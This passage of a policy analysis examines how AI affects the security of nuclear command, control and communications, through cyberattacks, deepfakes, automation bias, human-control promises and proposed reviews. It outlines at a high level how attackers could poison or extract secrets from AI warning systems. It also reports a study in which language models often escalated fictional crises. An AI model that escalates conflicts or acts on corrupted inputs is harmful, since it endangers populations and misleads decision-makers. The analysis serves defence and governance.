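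Recent progress therefore weakens several assumptions in the older studies without overturning them:

| Older assumption | What AI changes | What still protects NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced attacks take years and billions of dollars (Defense Science Board) | Finding software flaws is faster and cheaper | Tampering with parts before delivery still takes access and planning |
| Non-state groups probably have little ability of this kind (Lindsay) | They may be able to get skilled help from AI models | They still lack inside knowledge and a way to rehearse |
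| A forged launch order is less credible than other attacks (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer) | AI may help a forger find flaws in communications software | The order must still carry valid codes |
| A cyber weapon can fail once the target learns of it (Gartzke and Lindsay) | An attacker may find a replacement flaw sooner | The target can also use AI to find and repair flaws |

The change to Gartzke and Lindsay's assumption could make war less likely in some cases. An attacker that could quickly find another flaw might reveal one to prove its strength, and the two sides would then disagree less about who would win. But there is no public evidence that any state could do this against a rival's NC3.

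A misunderstanding seems a more plausible nuclear consequence of an AI-assisted cyberattack than a hacked missile. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine a state using AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional weapons. The target responds as if its nuclear deterrent had been attacked. This is the danger of entanglement that Acton described, but with a more capable attacker. If more groups can carry out such attacks, the target will also find it harder to tell who was responsible.

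### AI inside warning and planning systems

An attacker could also exploit the AI a state relies on. Altering the data a system learns from or receives might make it report a missile that isn't there or miss a real one. Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that attackers could extract secrets from a model, such as the locations of important bases, or disable it when commanders need it. Stolen locations could help an enemy plan a first strike, and the sudden loss of a warning system could look like the start of one.

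People often can't see how an AI model reached its conclusion, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues that draws on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing. Corrupted data could therefore be hard to notice. There have also been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data. Developers could use simulated crises instead, but a model would then learn the developers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

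It is unclear how much AI these systems already contain. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes this statement in his 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

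The two accounts are compatible if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to analyse large amounts of data, as its head said. The results of that analysis could still influence a warning or a war plan. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that several nuclear-armed states had explored using AI for early warning, but they didn't directly connect this with any state's efforts to launch on warning.

AI planning tools may also misjudge a rival's intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is much worse at this than at predicting where a missile will land, which it may do well because missiles follow physical laws. A planning tool that made this mistake, or that an attacker had corrupted, might present a military exercise as preparation for war. Both SIPRI papers also cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models often chose to escalate fictional crises. Those models are now well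 out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how current models would behave, though it is a good reason to test them.

AI in conventional weapons can also lead a state to change its nuclear plans. If AI helps a rival find mobile missiles and submarines, a state with a small arsenal may fear losing it and adopt launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. The state may do this even if the rival's AI works poorly, as long as it believes the AI works well. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure for now, but are more worried about smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

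An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that, during the May 2025 conflict, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But faster analysis wouldn't help much if the missile looked the same on radar whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional.

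### AI-made false information

Fake videos and reports can reach leaders through the press, their advisers or an angry public. Su and colleagues argue that the fakes that spread in India and Pakistan in May 2025 suggest that such material could have nuclear consequences even where no weapon system uses AI. A fake report that an enemy is dispersing its nuclear weapons might persuade a government to disperse its own. The enemy would see this real movement and respond, and both sides would then have good evidence of danger, even though the first report was fake.

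AI could also imitate a particular person. During the Cold War, an East German officer reported American plans that included false orders in computer-simulated voices, and AI has since made convincing imitations much easier to produce. A crew that follows its rules should reject a launch order without valid codes, however familiar the voice. Informal conversations are less well protected. If a general received a fake call in a colleague's voice saying that an air base had been destroyed, he or she might believe it and pass the news on.

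Deepfakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. A president who knows how easy they are to make might dismiss a rival's genuine denial when believing it could prevent a war. This is a good reason to keep official hotlines that verify the sender, since a familiar face or voice is now weak evidence of who is speaking.

The evidence for this danger is weaker than for AI-assisted hacking, because there is no public case of a fake changing a nuclear decision. Su and colleagues recommend a systematic study of how fakes affect escalation, and training to help military officers and diplomats recognize them.

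### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a machine can't act on a decision unless a person takes part in it. This should prevent a computer from launching a missile on its own, but, like the code locks on weapons, it doesn't help if the president believes a false warning.

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most serious dangers may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, even if it has no authority over nuclear weapons. If an intelligence chief, a military commander and a defense secretary all warned of an attack, a president could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when all three had relied on summaries from the same corrupted model.

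SIPRI's researchers cite Stanislav Petrov's doubts about the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as evidence of the value of human judgement. Petrov could see that the computer was reporting an oddly small attack, whereas an officer who saw only an AI system's conclusion that an attack was "very likely" would have much less to question.

People may also stop checking a system that is usually right, a problem known as automation bias. In a hypothetical example, a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and officers catch 90% of them, so one gets past. A new AI system produces two a year, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 30%, so an average of 1.4 a year get past, more than with the old system.

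The new system would be even worse against deliberate deception. A skilled attacker could make a forged alarm look like the cases the system handles well, so its greater accuracy on ordinary alarms might not help. If the officers caught forgeries at the same rates as other false alarms, the chance of a forgery getting past them would rise from 10% to 70%.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper from March, point out that people may also trust an AI system too little. An officer who distrusted it could ignore a real attack, so telling officers to be more sceptical isn't a complete answer.

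Gryazin suggests that human control requires, at a minimum, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can question its assumptions and level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to provide. A president with less than ten minutes to decide could ask where a warning came from, but might not get a useful answer in time.

Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people to authorize nuclear use at critical points. This would help against one person's mistake or panic, but much less against false information that they all received. They also recommend checking information against several sources and systems, which protects better against false information if at least one source doesn't pass through the same AI.

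### AI as a defence

The AI abilities that help attackers find flaws can also help the people who protect NC3. Defenders can give an AI system the design documents and source code, let it test a copy of the equipment, and ask the engineers about anything suspicious. An outside attacker would have to steal or guess much of this information.

After AI finds a flaw, engineers must write a repair, test it and install it without interrupting a system that has to work at all times. For old equipment, this might take months. AI could therefore leave a government with a long list of unrepaired flaws, which would be very valuable to a spy. Knowing about the flaws is probably still better, since a rival with similar AI may find the same ones.

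AI can also look for signs of an intruder. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has been making progress in using it to secure NC3 against cyberattack. This is probably one of the safer uses, because a security tool can alert staff without having any part in a launch decision. But false alarms could be a serious problem. If a network recorded a million events a day and the AI wrongly flagged one in 100,000, staff would have ten false alarms to investigate daily. These would be a nuisance in peacetime, but in a crisis, as Acton's work suggests, leaders might mistake one for the start of an attack.

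AI might also be used to check missile warnings. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In 1979 officers had to compare the false warning with raw satellite data and radar reports. An AI system might do this in seconds and report that the sensors showed nothing.

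The checking system would need its own route to the sensors, or false data could mislead it too. It would also become a target, since an attacker planning a real strike might corrupt it to cast doubt on a true warning. Officers would therefore need to see the sensor readings behind its advice and practise working without it.

Su and colleagues point out that AI could also give leaders more time by processing warning data faster. Whether this makes a crisis safer depends on how governments use the time. If analysis took one minute instead of three, leaders could spend the other two checking the warning, or a military could design its plans around a faster response. Kimball worries about the second possibility, because speed may leave people too little time to oversee decisions and the plans behind them.

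### Promises of human control

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear decisions:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022; its own nuclear posture review, 2022; joint statement with China, November 2024; international military AI summit, September 2024 |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022; military AI summit, September 2024 |
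| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024; attended the September 2024 summit but didn't endorse its text |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the text of the September 2024 summit |
| Russia | No clear official position as of October 2025; the commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in nuclear decisions was "currently impractical" |
| India | No clear official position as of October 2025; retired military analysts have called for human oversight |
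| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position as of October 2025 |

The commitments differ in scope. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French paper covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, and the summit's *Blueprint for Action*, which more than 60 countries endorsed, uses the same language. Taken literally, this wider wording applies to early warning and intelligence as well as to the launch order. Pakistan endorsed the *Blueprint*, so it has accepted a broader commitment than China has.

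Even the wider wording doesn't specify what a person must be able to see or do. An officer who approved every AI-generated warning without checking it might satisfy the promise. Another passage in the 2022 joint paper comes closer to the real problem by calling for procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis.

In 2023, the United States tried to extend the promise to other countries through a political declaration on military AI. A draft contained the sentence on nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted it. In March 2025, Su and colleagues reported that consultations with American allies had shown a need for more discussion. The October report adds that officials from countries without nuclear weapons feared that emphasizing human control might seem to legitimize human decisions to use them. That objection is reasonable for a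 country that wants nobody to use nuclear weapons, but omitting the sentence did not make existing arsenals safer.

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which supports human judgement and control over the use of force and addresses the risk of AI technology spreading to non-state groups. Su and colleagues compared the resolution with four other international documents on military AI and found that only the summit's *Blueprint* explicitly dealt with attacks on AI systems. Governments have thus paid more attention to keeping people in charge than to protecting the information those people receive.

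### Reviews and rules for AI

Isabelle Williams of NTI argued in September 2026 that fail-safe reviews must now examine AI because it may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Those reviews assumed that systems would behave largely as designed, people would remain central to decisions, and engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. AI can also affect many parts of a nuclear system at once, and private companies largely drive its development. Williams adds that developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

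The argument about testing is the most convincing. A mechanical lock that passes its test should behave the same way next year, but a new version of an AI model may behave differently from the one tested. Reviews would also have to be faster, because the last American review finished about two years after the 2022 defence act that ordered it, and AI models can change a great deal in two years.

Williams gives less evidence about how much AI is used in nuclear systems. Many of the uses she mentions, such as targeting and decision support, come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. This uncertainty is a reason for a review, which could begin by finding out where nuclear systems already use AI. The review would need to include private companies, since Su and colleagues think some nuclear contractors or subcontractors are likely to adopt AI. A promise that covers only the launch decision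 wouldn't apply to a supplier that uses AI to write software for a missile.

Gryazin suggests checking in such reviews whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is clear who is responsible for each decision, and whether people can interrupt or override an automated process. He was responding to the Rome Declaration of July 2026, in which Nobel laureates and other experts called for fail-safe reviews and for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The reviews are more practical in the short term because each government can start alone, and because a treaty would have to define "reckless".

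The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 primer examines what AI would do inside NC3, covering strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the institute to support renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapon systems, and for its recommendation that policymakers and diplomats receive more training in AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) focuses on agreements between states and argues that they must turn the general principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

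The two approaches would work well together because a promise of human control is too vague to check, and a separate rule for each function could make it specific. For early warning, states might agree that an officer must always be able to see sensor data that no AI has processed. For decision support, they might require a label on each AI-generated recommendation. Rivals would still have trouble verifying each other's compliance, but each government could test its own staff against the rules.

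SIPRI's proposals have become more specific. In March 2025 its researchers mostly asked what existing rules on military AI could offer, and called for clear limits on its use in nuclear forces. In June they recommended working through crisis scenarios to develop better training, hotlines and systems for notifying other states. SIPRI did some of this in September 2025, when diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states met in Stockholm for two days. They discussed three scenarios and considered whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI didn't describe the scenarios or report any conclusions in its announcement, but said the discussions would inform a later publication.

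The October report suggests that states ban autonomous systems for delivering nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues think no such system is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept, although Russia's Poseidon drone could be an obstacle. They would consider including weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because a state could otherwise avoid the ban by calling a weapon conventional. Including them would make the ban more effective but less popular with armed forces that want autonomous conventional weapons.

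They also suggest a shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", for AI in nuclear systems. This could stop a malfunctioning model from making a crisis worse, but an attacker who took control of it could disable a state's warning or planning tools just before a strike. The switch would be safer if the remaining equipment could detect an attack and carry orders without AI, and if crews regularly practised using it that way.
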